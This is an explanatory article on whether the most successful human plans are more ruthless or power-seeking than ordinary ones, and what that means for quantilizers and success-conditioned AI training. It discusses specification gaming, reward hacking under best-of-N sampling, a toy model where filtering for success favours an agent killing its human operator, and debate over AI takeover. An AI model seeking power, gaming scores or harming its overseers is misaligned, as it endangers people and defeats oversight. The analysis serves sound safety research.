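# Whether the most successful human plans are more ruthless and power-seeking than ordinary ones

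## Why it matters which human plans succeed

Suppose a thousand people each write a plan for winning the market for a new product, and judges keep the ten they think most likely to work. Most of the thousand will be ordinary plans to build something better or sell it cheaper. Some will include lying to customers, threatening a supplier or ignoring a regulation. Others will aim to buy every rival, along with the only factory that makes a key part. If 5% of the thousand plans involve deception, the ten that the judges keep could still include no deceptive plans, or five.

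The question of which human plans succeed has become a practical one in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. One proposal is to have an AI system draw on the plans that people would make and act only on those most likely to succeed. This is appealing because people's plans are mostly harmless. Whether the most successful plans are equally harmless is a question about people, so evidence from careers, firms, elections and political history is relevant.

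The *base distribution* is the full range of plans people would make for a task, each weighted by how likely it is, before any filter for success. *Conditioning on success* means keeping only the plans that reach a given level of success, then examining or sampling from them. The *top quantile*, written q, is the most successful fraction of the plans, so the best 10 plans out of 1,000 give q = 0.01, or the top 1%. The *lift* of a tactic is its share among successful plans divided by its share among all plans. If 2 of the 10 best plans are deceptive, compared with 50 of all 1,000, deception has a lift of 20% / 5% = 4. A lift of 1 means the tactic is as common among successful plans as among all plans, and a lift below 1 means it is less common.

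### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. She was responding to a weakness of maximisers, which pick whichever action scores highest on a numerical measure of their goal and can do great damage to anything the measure leaves out. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. This kind of failure has already happened on a small scale. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program for the boat-racing game Coastrunners that went round in a small circle to hit a single boost, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

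A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, each weighted by how likely a person would be to take it. It estimates each action's expected success, ranks the actions, and discards all but the top fraction q. It then picks at random from those that remain, keeping their relative weights, so a plan that fifty people would have made is fifty times as likely to be picked as a plan that one person would have made. In Carey's notation, an action a that people take with probability D(a) is picked with probability D(a)/q if it lies above the cut-off and zero if it lies below. An action exactly on the cut-off gets the remaining probability, so that the total is one.

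At q = 1, the filter discards nothing and the system imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, the system becomes a full optimiser, which always takes the highest-scoring action that people had any chance of taking. With the thousand market plans, the system picks at random from all of them at q = 1 and from the best ten at q = 0.01, and it always picks the judges' favourite at q = 0.001.

Without the random draw, a system asked only for a plan that is good enough could still choose an extreme one. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues give an example in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*: a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence might first consider making as many as is physically possible, and that plan passes the test. A quantilizer would rarely draw that plan, because hardly anyone who needs paper clips would plan that way.

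MIRI's hope in 2015 was that the same would hold for power. Advanced AI systems may have a default incentive to seize control of resources. But if the base distribution "labels these policies bizarre", as MIRI put it, a quantilizer will be less likely to adopt them. (The strength of the incentive is itself in dispute, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the leading arguments for it too weak; MIRI's reasoning is conditional and takes the incentive as given.)

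The argument therefore rests on the factual premise that plans for seizing resources are rare among human plans. Extreme rarity does protect, because a 0.01-quantilizer can raise the probability of an action at most a hundredfold, so a plan that one person in a million would make stays rare after the filter. But much of the conduct that should worry a designer is far more common. If 5% of market plans involve deception, the hundredfold limit allows every plan in the top 1% to be deceptive. How many are depends on how much more common deception is among the most successful plans than among market plans overall.

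MIRI conceded that quantilizers depend strongly on how the base distribution is specified. Taylor and colleagues saw this as the main problem, because it is hard to define a distribution whose top 1% will probably solve the task but from which a random draw is still safe. Their condition requires a draw from the whole distribution to be safe, but the system acts only on the top 1%. Selecting the top 1% does not itself make the system cautious. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision-makers that tend to seek power when their base distribution is uniform, meaning that every option starts out equally likely. Any claim that successful plans are dangerous presupposes some distribution over plans, as *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues, and so does any claim that they are safe.

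Carey compared maximisers, imitators and quantilizers on three simulated tasks. He gathered human attempts at each task, gave the systems a flawed score to pursue, and measured their results by the true score. The maximisers did badly on all three. In one task, the flawed score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation on that task, as Carey had expected, because the human attempts it copied were also better by the true score. In the other two tasks, a car between two hills and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Three toy tasks are limited evidence, but they show that keeping the top human attempts doesn't guarantee an improvement.

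*Quantilization*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. However, its close relatives are in regular use. Best-of-N sampling, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) defines it, generates N candidate responses and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. With N = 100, the chosen response ranks on average in about the top 1% of what the model would have produced. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the idea to plans by asking a language model trained on human writing how a good person would do the task, sampling many answers and keeping the best.

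Developers also train systems on selections of this kind. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes the principle as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed", and counts it as a core component of the training that language models receive after their initial training. A single round changes behaviour cautiously, but Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that for a broad class of decision problems, repeated rounds converge to the best performance possible using only actions the starting system had some chance of taking. A developer can therefore reach the full-optimisation extreme of the quantilizer by small steps.

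All these systems draw on a model of human plans, and the model can be wrong. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ideal statistical imitator in a novel situation must give some weight to actions its human demonstrators would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. Further training for reward can then amplify that weight. The scores can also be wrong. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in robot-control models, sampling more candidates makes it more likely that the top candidate's score is an overestimate. Either error could let through dangerous plans that no human would have made, so evidence about people addresses only part of the risk.

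### Tactics, power and personality

A *ruthless tactic* is deceiving or coercing others, or breaking rules, for advantage. *Power accumulation* is gaining control of resources, people or offices beyond what the immediate task needs. Writers on AI risk tend to mention the two together. Taylor and colleagues, for instance, list manipulating and deceiving operators alongside competing for scarce resources as incentives that designers should remove. But either can easily occur without the other. A shopkeeper who lies about a rival's hygiene to keep one lease has been ruthless but has gained little or no power. A company that buys its suppliers one by one, at fair prices and with every approval, accumulates power without deceiving anyone. Deception, coercion and rule-breaking also need to be counted separately, because evidence of one can be poor evidence of another. An assault conviction, for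 example, is a poor sign that someone is good at lying.

Power is the harder of the two to measure. Cohen and colleagues cite a formal definition of it as the ability to accomplish a randomly sampled goal, which helps to explain why planners with different aims might want it. In many records, though, success is itself power, because the winner of an election holds an office and a market leader controls a market. If that office or market counts as accumulated power, power will be over-represented among successes by definition. Counting only power "beyond what the immediate task needs" keeps the question from being trivial, but it requires judgement in each case.

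Most studies of ruthlessness and success measure people's traits rather than the tactics in their plans. For example, psychologists ask people how manipulative or disagreeable they are and compare the answers with incomes or ranks. Such findings are indirect evidence about which plans work, because a manipulative manager may win promotion with an honest plan, and a scrupulous one may win it by telling a single lie. Traits and tactics are harder to separate in language models. A prompt that asks for the plan of an extremely capable person, one of the refinements in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, changes which people the model imitates, so the model may also imitate whatever traits go with capability in human writing.

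### Cause and composition

Whether a tactic causes success is one question, and whether it is over-represented among successes is another. The causal question compares a plan with itself: would the same firm, with the same product and the same money, have done worse without the lie? The composition question compares two shares, that of lies among successful plans and that of lies among all plans. By Bayes' rule,

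lift = P(tactic | success) / P(tactic) = P(success | tactic) / P(success).

The lift is thus the success rate of plans that contain the tactic divided by the success rate of all plans, regardless of why those plans succeeded. When the two rates are close, the tactic is about as common among successful plans as among all plans. Russo gives the example of two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and that a decision-maker picks equally often. The better option makes up 50% of the choices and 50.5% of the successes, a lift of 1.01.

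A tactic can have a high lift even if it has no effect on success. Suppose that 200 of the thousand market plans come from rich firms and 800 from poor ones, and that rich firms supply eight of the ten best plans. Suppose also that lying makes no difference to any plan's chances, but 20% of the rich firms' plans involve lies and only 5% of the poor firms' plans do. Then 80 of the thousand plans are deceptive, or 8%, while the expected number among the ten best is 1.7 (8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.05), or 17%. Deception has a lift of about 2.1 only because rich firms lie more often and also supply most of the best plans.

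A tactic can also help everyone who uses it and still have a lift below 1. Suppose lying doubles any firm's chances of success, but poor firms lie in 12% of their plans and rich firms in only 2%. Suppose also that 4% of honest plans succeed at rich firms and 0.25% at poor ones. If 10% of all plans are deceptive, then only about 8% of the successful ones are.

A manager deciding whether to lie needs to know whether lying makes a plan more likely to succeed. Anyone who samples from successful plans needs to know how often those plans include lying, because they take whole plans, including any lies that didn't help. In the case where lying has no effect, a system that picked from the ten best plans would still act deceptively 17% of the time, about twice as often as a system that imitated people at random. The effect of lying also matters to a designer who wants to repair the filter. Removing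 the deceptive plans from the top ten would lose little if the lies had no effect, but would reduce success if the lies put those plans there.

Historical evidence also reflects luck. A quantilizer ranks plans by expected success, meaning how well they would do on average, while the historical record shows only how plans turned out. Russo illustrates the difference with a choice among 100 options with payoffs between 0 and 1. One reliably yields about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 and vary between the extremes. A filter that keeps only fairly high payoffs favours the reliable option, but with a high enough threshold it starts to favour the volatile ones, which do worse on average but occasionally yield almost the maximum. If ruthless tactics are similarly risky, ending in either a fortune or a prison sentence, they could be common among the most successful plans in the historical record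 and still be rare among the plans with the highest expected success. The record may also omit people who tried such tactics and failed, which would create survivorship bias.

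## How selecting on results changes the mix of tactics

A tactic's lift is P(success | tactic) / P(success). When success means reaching the top fraction q of plans, P(success) is q. Since P(success | tactic) cannot exceed 1, the lift cannot exceed 1/q, and it equals 1/q only if every plan with the tactic succeeds. This generalizes the hundredfold limit on a 0.01-quantilizer, which Carey proves for single actions. The limit also applies to harm. In MIRI's account of Taylor's result, drawing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of drawing from the whole base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times.

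Lift has a second ceiling because no tactic can make up more than 100% of the successes. If 5% of plans are ruthless, their lift cannot exceed 20, however small q is. In the top 10%, the 1/q ceiling is lower, at 10, so at most half of the plans can be ruthless (10 × 5%).

These are worst cases. The actual lift depends on how the results of ruthless plans compare with those of ordinary ones. A tactic can have a lift above 1 because it raises average results, because it makes results more variable, or because the people who use it have some other advantage, such as money.

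### Higher averages and wider spreads

Suppose that 5% of plans are ruthless, and that the results of ordinary plans follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between -1 and 1. If ruthlessness adds 0.5 to a plan's result, ruthless plans make up about 10% of the top 10% and 15% of the top 1%. Their share keeps growing as selection gets stricter, because a small shift in a normal curve makes a large proportional difference far out in its tail.

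Now suppose that ruthlessness lowers the average result but makes results more variable, so that ruthless plans have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The cut-off for the top 1% of all plans is then about 2.36. About 2.8% of ruthless plans exceed it, compared with 0.9% of ordinary ones. Ruthless plans above the cut-off therefore make up 0.14% of all plans (0.05 × 2.8%), and ordinary ones make up 0.86% (0.95 × 0.9%), for a total of 1%. This means ruthless plans are about 14% of the top 1%, a lift of 2.8, even though ruthlessness lowers the average result. The same calculation at other cut-offs gives the following shares.

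| Plans kept | Ruthless share if the tactic adds 0.5 to results | Ruthless share if it lowers the mean by 0.5 and widens the spread to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 5% |
| Top half | 7% | 4% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Top 1% | 15% | 14% |
| Top 0.1% | 20% | 34% |

The harmful tactic is less common in the top half than among all plans. A result of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean for both groups, so about 16% of each group exceeds it, and selecting at that cutoff leaves the tactic's share unchanged. With any stricter cutoff, the tactic is more common than among all plans (the lift is above 1). In the top 0.1%, this harmful but risky tactic is more common than the tactic that helps.

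So an observer can't tell from the lift at one cut-off whether a tactic works. The bottom of the ranking is more informative. If ruthlessness adds 0.5 to every result, ruthless plans should be rare among the worst failures. If it widens the spread of results, they should be common there too, and in the example they make up about 44% of the worst 1%. Someone studying narcissistic chief executives, for example, would want to count failures as well as successes.

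*A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete for first place. Each firm's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. As the number of competitors grows, the mean matters less, and the winner is likely to be the firm with the highest variance. This also gives firms with a low mean a reason to gamble, since they have little other chance of finishing first.

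Economic forecasting is a real example. Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, and supports this with two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. The professional forecasts were quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation over three years, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The forecasters who had big successes by going against the consensus were the worst over the long term. Someone who often makes extreme predictions will sometimes be right, and will be wrong the rest of the time.

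### Money and other advantages

In the earlier example of a thousand market plans, deception had a lift of about 2.1 only because rich firms lied more often and supplied most of the best plans.

When a tactic has no effect within any group, its lift is the average of the groups' lifts, weighted by the share of the tactic's users in each group. Rich firms made 20% of the plans and 80% of the top ten, so their lift was 4. Poor firms made 80% of the plans and 20% of the top ten, so their lift was 0.25. Half of the deceptive plans came from each group, so deception had a lift of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 2.1.

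So if a tactic has lift only because it is more common among those with an advantage, its lift can't exceed that of the advantage itself. If deception had a lift of 6 in this market, the difference in wealth between firms couldn't fully explain it. A researcher can also compare rich firms only with rich firms and poor firms only with poor ones. In the example, the lift of deception then falls to 1. Studies of Indian election candidates with criminal cases need the same comparison, because those candidates may also have more money to spend. It works only for advantages that someone has measured, and talent, nerve and family connections are harder to measure than money.

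### Ranking plans by what happened or by what to expect

How much the spread matters depends on whether the filter ranks plans by realised or expected success. The calculation above used realised success, but a quantilizer uses expected success, which can give a very different result.

Ruthless plans have more varied results than ordinary ones. If all the variation within each group is luck, every ruthless plan has an expected result of −0.5 and every ordinary plan has an expected result of 0. A judge who knew these expected results would rank every ordinary plan above every ruthless one, so the top 1% would contain no ruthless plans. More realistically, plans of both kinds differ in quality as well as in luck. Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups and luck accounts for the rest of the spread. Ruthless plans then make up about 0.8% of the top 1% by expected result,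 compared with 14% of the top 1% by actual result.

But the wider spread could also come from quality, if most ruthless plans are foolish and a few are brilliant in ways that a good judge could recognise beforehand. Ranking by expected success would then leave the share at 14%. Evidence about the spread of results can't show which case applies unless it separates luck from quality.

Real judges also make mistakes. Their errors may be larger for ruthless plans than for ordinary ones, perhaps because ruthless plans depend on nobody finding out. If so, some ruthless plans will get scores that are far too high, and the filter will select them just as it would select lucky results. A careful judge can reduce this problem by moving uncertain estimates closer to the average for plans of that type.

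Machine learning provides a clear example of the difference. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies models that learn from records of past behaviour, each labelled with the reward it earned. Such a model learns which actions tended to accompany which rewards, and when the user asks for a high reward, it takes the actions that went with it.

In their simplest example, the records contain three actions equally often. One is safe and always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average. Among the records with a reward of exactly 1, two-thirds chose the safe action and one-third chose this gamble. A model that copies these records gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5), when it could have earned 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the records in which the gamble lost are labeled with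 a different reward, so the model doesn't copy them. The gamble makes up a third of all the records and a third of the successful ones, so its lift is only 1, but this still means that filtering for success did not make a bad bet any rarer.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably reach a target only if selecting the records that reached it doesn't change the apparent odds of chance events. Selecting winning gambles violates this condition, because it leaves only records in which the gambler wins. They fix this by grouping the records so that a record's group doesn't depend on luck, then replacing each record's reward with its group's average. In the gambling task, this raised the model's average reward from about 0 to the maximum of 1. On scales with the same maximum, it raised performance from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, and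 from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent.

A developer can therefore remove much of the spread effect by running each plan many times and keeping the plans with the best averages. Historians can't do this because each campaign or company happened only once. They can only average over similar cases, and they may disagree about which cases are similar.

### Missing failures

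Historians also face the problem that many failures leave no trace. Jerker Denrell, a scholar of organisations, has studied what happens when managers learn only from firms that have survived. According to Krakovsky (2004), his interest in the problem began at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win over sceptics. Denrell realised that failing spectacularly required the same qualities, because a founder with a bad idea can lose a lot of money only by sticking with it and persuading others to pay for it.

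He argues that risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, while cautious ones end in the middle. The firms that fail then close or change course, and information about what they did becomes scarce. An observer who looks at the remaining firms will find that risk-taking goes with success, even if it makes no difference on average across all firms, including those that failed.

In the earlier example, the ruthless plans have a mean result of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If every plan with a result below −1 disappears from the record, 37% of the ruthless plans and 16% of the ordinary ones are lost. The surviving ruthless plans average about 0.40 and the surviving ordinary ones 0.29, so ruthless tactics seem to raise results slightly when they actually lower them by half a point.

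Missing failures also distort the lift. Ruthless plans are 5% of all plans but only 3.8% of the plans on record. The record still includes all the best plans, and 14% of the top 1% are ruthless. A researcher who divides 14% by 3.8% gets a lift of 3.7, when the true lift is 2.8. People remember the top of the ranking best, so the error is usually in the denominator, because nobody knows how many people tried the same thing and failed without leaving a record.

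Better records would not remove all of the bias. Krakovsky reports Denrell's view that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know the outcome, calling a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. Similarly, a biographer may describe a winner's threats as toughness and a loser's as bullying, or may search a famous founder's life for misconduct that nobody would look for in a bankrupt founder's. These errors push the measured lift in opposite directions, so a study that codes tactics from biographies needs coders who don't know the outcome.

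### When extreme success says less

In the normal-curve examples, the share of ruthless plans keeps rising as the filter tightens, but it doesn't have to. In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu published two models in which the most successful people are less skilled, on average, than people who did slightly less well. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains both. In one, people go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. In the other, random noise affects everyone's performance. Highly skilled people still do well in both models, but they are rare and people of moderate skill are common, so when luck is powerful enough, lucky people of moderate skill outnumber them at the very top.

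There is some evidence of this pattern in real careers. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) linked Swedish men's scores on the cognitive test for military service to their later earnings. Average scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000), then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. The test doesn't measure motivation or social skill, which may matter more at that level. In pop music, Liu analysed 8,297 acts in the US Billboard charts from 1980 to 2008. According to *A normative theory of luck*, after an act reached the top 20, its next single typically peaked between 40 and 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single.

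In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) worked out when repeated selection has this effect. They simulated 50 firms, half with high skill (1) and half with low skill (0). Each firm's performance was its skill plus a random amount of luck that stayed the same for the firm's life. In every period, the worst 10% of firms closed and new ones took their place, each with a 50% chance of high skill.

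When luck followed a normal curve, the proportion of highly skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a curve with much longer tails, the proportion rose at first and then fell back almost to 50%, so firms that had survived for 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived for 20. By then, selection had made survival so difficult that only firms with enormous luck remained, and one point of skill made almost no difference.

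Denrell and colleagues prove that, as the bar for success rises, the share of highly skilled firms among those above it returns to its starting value if and only if luck is *long-tailed*. A distribution is long-tailed if a result that passes a very high bar is almost certain to pass a slightly higher one too. Formally, P(X > c + y) / P(X > c) approaches 1 as c grows, for any fixed y.

The proof is about skill, but it applies to anything that adds a fixed amount to results, including a ruthless tactic. If the tactic adds 0.5 and the long-tailed curve from the simulations replaces the normal one, ruthless plans rise from 5% of all plans to about 7% of the top quarter, then fall to 6% of the top 10% and 5.1% of the top 1%. With the normal curve, they were 15% of the top 1%. Long tails also weaken the effect of spread. If ruthless results are spread 50% more widely than ordinary ones but both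 have these long tails, the ruthless share never exceeds about 7.3%, however strict the filter. The figure of 34% for the top 0.1% therefore depends heavily on the normal curve.

Which curve fits depends on the field. Denrell and colleagues point out that a person who runs 100 metres in 15 seconds will never run it in under 10 by luck, but an investor with no special skill can have a spectacular year. They cite evidence that wealth and firm size have long tails. Long tails alone don't determine how selection changes the mix of tactics, however, because a tactic may multiply results rather than add to them. A firm that corners a market, for example, may double its profits whatever their size. Many economic results have a long-tailed shape called log-normal, which means their logarithms follow a normal curve. Doubling such a result adds a fixed amount to its logarithm, and taking logarithms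 doesn't change anyone's rank, so the original normal-curve figures apply again.

The decline in skill also requires lasting luck. In a second version of the simulation, each firm got new luck in every period, and the proportion of skilled firms rose steadily even with long tails, because survivors had passed many separate tests. Lasting luck is common in practice, since early winners attract customers, money and attention. Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* gives the example of Microsoft, which had an early introduction to IBM's chairman and benefited for decades as customers became locked into its products. Careful selection can also make early luck persist. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) shows that even an organisation with the best possible procedure for finding the abler of two people will favour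 the one who does well early on.

A wide spread of results is a handicap when success means avoiding disaster many times. Suppose a plan must score above −1 in each of ten rounds, with new luck every time. An ordinary plan from the normal-curve example passes a single round 84% of the time and all ten 18% of the time. A ruthless plan, with its lower mean and wider spread, passes a single round 63% of the time and all ten only 1% of the time. Ruthless plans therefore fall from 5% of those that start to about 0.3% of those that finish, although they had a lift of 2.8 among the top 1% of results in a single round. Records of people who made one great fortune may thus lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour from records of people who kept a position for thirty years.

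### Actions that widen later options

So far, each plan has had a single result, but plans unfold step by step, and an early step can make later ones easier. A toy model from the AI safety debate shows how much this could matter. An agent must build a tower of N bricks in N steps while a clumsy human operator stands nearby. At each step, it randomly places a normal brick (probability 1/4), places a wobbly brick (1/4), does nothing (almost 1/2), or kills the operator and places a normal brick. Safety training has reduced the probability p of the last action to 10^-20 per step. The filter keeps only the sequences that finish the tower.

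In the first version of the model, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones, so any step that adds a brick counts as a success. About half of all steps add one. Conditioning on success therefore only rules out doing nothing, which roughly doubles the chance of killing at each step, from p to 2p. The probability that a finished tower involved no killing is 1/(1 + 2p)^N, so the chance that it involved any stays negligible until the tower has more than 10^19 bricks.

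In the second version, the operator knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. An agent that leaves the operator alive must place a normal brick every time, which has probability (1/4)^N. An agent that kills the operator at the first step can then use either kind of brick, so it has about a 1/2 chance of getting each later step right. The probability of killing the operator first and then finishing the tower is about p × (1/2)^(N−1). Including the sequences in which the killing comes later, the odds that a finished tower involved killing are about 4p × 2^N to 1.

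Every extra brick doubles those odds. With 30 bricks they are about 1 in 23 billion. They pass even odds at 65 bricks, and at 75 they are about 1,500 to 1, so more than 99.9% of the finished towers involve killing. More safety training only raises the number of bricks at which this happens. To keep the odds below even for a tower of 1,000 bricks, p would have to be below about 2^-1000. The result holds under several changes to the rules, such as letting the agent kill only at the first step, or having the operator knock over a wobbly tower only some of the time.

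In the first version, killing helps place only one brick, while in the second it permanently doubles the number of moves that work. Most lies are closer to the first version because they help with one sale or one vote. Gaining control of a company, a budget or a police force is closer to the second because it makes many later steps easier. If the model is a guide, power accumulation should have a higher lift in long projects than in short ones, while a lie that helps only once should show no such trend. The action that makes more moves work need not be violent or dishonest. An agent that politely persuaded the operator to leave the room would have the same advantage, and if persuasion were more likely than killing, it would be more common among the finished towers.

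The size of the effect depends on how bad the agent is at its task. In the tower example, the agent acts at random, each step is independent of the last, and one mistake ruins everything, so only about one sequence in 10^42 completes a 75-brick tower. Selecting for completed towers is therefore far stricter than keeping the top 1%. Keeping a fraction q of plans can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, which here allows an enormous increase. The chance that the agent kills at some point in 75 random steps is about 7.5 × 10^-19, and a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% could raise this to 7.5 × 10^-17 at most. For an action with a base probability of one in a million to appear in half of the selected plans, a single filter would have to keep no more than one plan in 500,000. Repeated rounds of training are more worrying because the ceilings multiply. Two rounds that each keep the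 top 1% allow an increase of up to 10,000-fold.

Human planners are much better than this agent. A person who knew about the operator would stop using wobbly bricks, and would rebuild the tower if it fell. If a competent person gets each step right 98% of the time without power and 99% of the time with it, their chance of finishing 75 steps is 22% without power and 47% with it. If few people seize power at the start, doing so has a lift of about 2.1, which is a real effect but much smaller than the model's.

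Larger advantages still compound quickly. If power raised the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 88%, those who had it would be more than a thousand times as likely to complete all 75 steps. Some human projects may be like that. Founding a dynasty or taking over an industry involves a long series of uncertain steps, and money or office can help with nearly all of them. But people respond to power in ways the toy model leaves out. Rivals form alliances, regulators intervene and subordinates defect, and each of these can make later steps harder. In the model, nobody tries to stop the agent once the operator is dead.

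## Whether successful plans are dangerous whoever makes them

In the tower model, the agent often kills the operator in runs where the tower gets finished, even though it acts at random and isn't trying to harm the operator. Some AI safety researchers think that nearly all plans that would achieve very hard goals are dangerous in the same way. If they are right, drawing plans from people would offer little protection, because any plan good enough to reach such a goal would probably be dangerous, whoever wrote it.

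### Drawing a plan at random

Rob Bensinger argued for this view in 2023, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. The reader knows only that the plan would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

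One reason is that a goal this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. Another is that plans are more likely to succeed if they also gather resources and eliminate threats, almost regardless of the goal. People's bodies, food and water are resources that could be used for something else, and people are a threat because they could build a rival AI. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are harmless but thinks the vast majority are not, and says the danger is "in the task itself" rather than in the mind that makes the plan.

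Only some of this applies to human plans. Human projects produce dangerous knowledge, and money and allies help with most human goals. But human planners need other people to build factories, staff offices and buy products, so killing everyone would ruin nearly any human plan. This leaves the milder prediction that successful human plans should involve more power accumulation than unsuccessful ones, and perhaps more attacks on rivals.

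In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one reader doubted that even a randomly drawn plan would probably be lethal. A plan to take over the world may have more variations that still work, but it may also take longer to describe. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a plan's probability of being drawn, and a takeover adds 20 bits, less than three typed letters. Each takeover plan is then about a million times less likely to be drawn than its peaceful counterpart, so takeover plans would have to outnumber peaceful ones by more than a million to one for the draw to favor them. They might outnumber them by that much, but Bensinger's reasons don't establish that they do.

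Another commenter expected the short successful plans to be instructions to run some strange computer program and follow its output. The program would build a powerful AI and the AI would do the damage, so an argument meant to show why AI is dangerous would already depend on AI being dangerous. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world. That is a fair defence of his claim about random plans, but the extra step makes them a worse guide to human plans, which normally set out what people will do.

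It is also unclear how hard a goal must be before the argument applies. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, contains an earlier version in which the goal is to cure cancer. Wentworth claims that most plans that would work involve acquiring resources in ways unfriendly to people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to be very specific to respect them.

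The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied by replacing the cancer cure with other goals: beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the United States and taking over the galaxy, among others. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, because programs already beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer should also count as dangerous, and guessed that proving the Riemann hypothesis was safe.

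Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how much it involves the rest of the world. A program can prove a theorem without dealing with anyone, but founding a company requires dealing with other people. Most evidence about ruthless people comes from tasks like the latter, where they can deceive customers and threaten rivals.

### What the world fixes and what the planner decides

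Alex Turner, whose doctoral research was on why different goals favour the same means, pointed out in a 2026 reply that Bensinger had conflated two claims. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most goals give an AI reasons to do similar things, such as seeking power. Bensinger's claim, which Turner calls *success-conditioned convergence*, is that most plans that achieve a single hard goal are dangerous.

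Evidence that power helps with most goals is therefore not evidence that most successful plans seek it. Turner's theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* describe how often a given way of making decisions leads to power as the goal varies. A private army would help with almost any political aim, but that doesn't mean most people who get a law changed have one.

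Turner's main objection is that nobody can say what most successful plans are like without choosing a distribution over them. Weighting plans by length is one choice, and it amounts to an assumption about how an AI finds plans. An AI that is averse to lying will choose a different plan from an AI that hates people, even if both plans would work.

He then separates how much success a planner must give up to stay safe, which Turner calls the *alignment tax*, from whether the planner chooses to give it up. The world determines the size of the tax, because it determines which plans would succeed. Suppose the best plan for winning a market involves deception and has a 90% chance of success, while the best honest plan has an 80% chance. The tax on honesty is then 10 percentage points, which an honest manager accepts and a ruthless one doesn't.

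A goal such as torturing everyone forever has no safe version, so the danger lies entirely in the goal. For other goals, safe plans are easy to find and work just as well, so any danger comes from the planner. Bensinger's example lies between these two cases, and neither he nor Turner has measured how much harder safe plans are to find or how much less well they work.

The risk of sampling from successful plans depends on the share that are deceptive, not on the tax on honesty. Suppose that 100 plans tie for the best and 95 of them are deceptive. The tax is zero, because five honest plans do equally well, but a system that picks at random from the 100 will pick a deceptive one 95% of the time. If instead the best plan is deceptive and has a 90% chance of success, while the next 99 are honest and have a 60% chance, the tax is 30 percentage points, but a random pick from the 100 is deceptive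 only 1% of the time. The designer of a quantilizer therefore needs to know the share of deceptive plans, while a designer who can recognise and remove deceptive plans needs to know the tax.

Turner allows that training an AI hard for success might, by default, produce one that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans.

One commenter thought this possibility deserved more attention, and compared it to gas in two equal containers joined by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on the left. They could in principle succeed by tracking the particles and moving the door very quickly to let them through only to the left. But a good first explanation of their failure is still that very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. With 100 particles, about 14% of arrangements have more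 than 55 on the left. With 10,000 particles, fewer than one in 10^23 have more than 5,500 on the left.

Similarly, if most computer programs that would lead to brain emulation would also kill everyone, that might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI would do so, even if someone could design a safer one. The commenter claimed only that Turner's argument hadn't shown that AI is unlike the gas. Turner replied that how much the planner matters depends on the task and its alignment tax.

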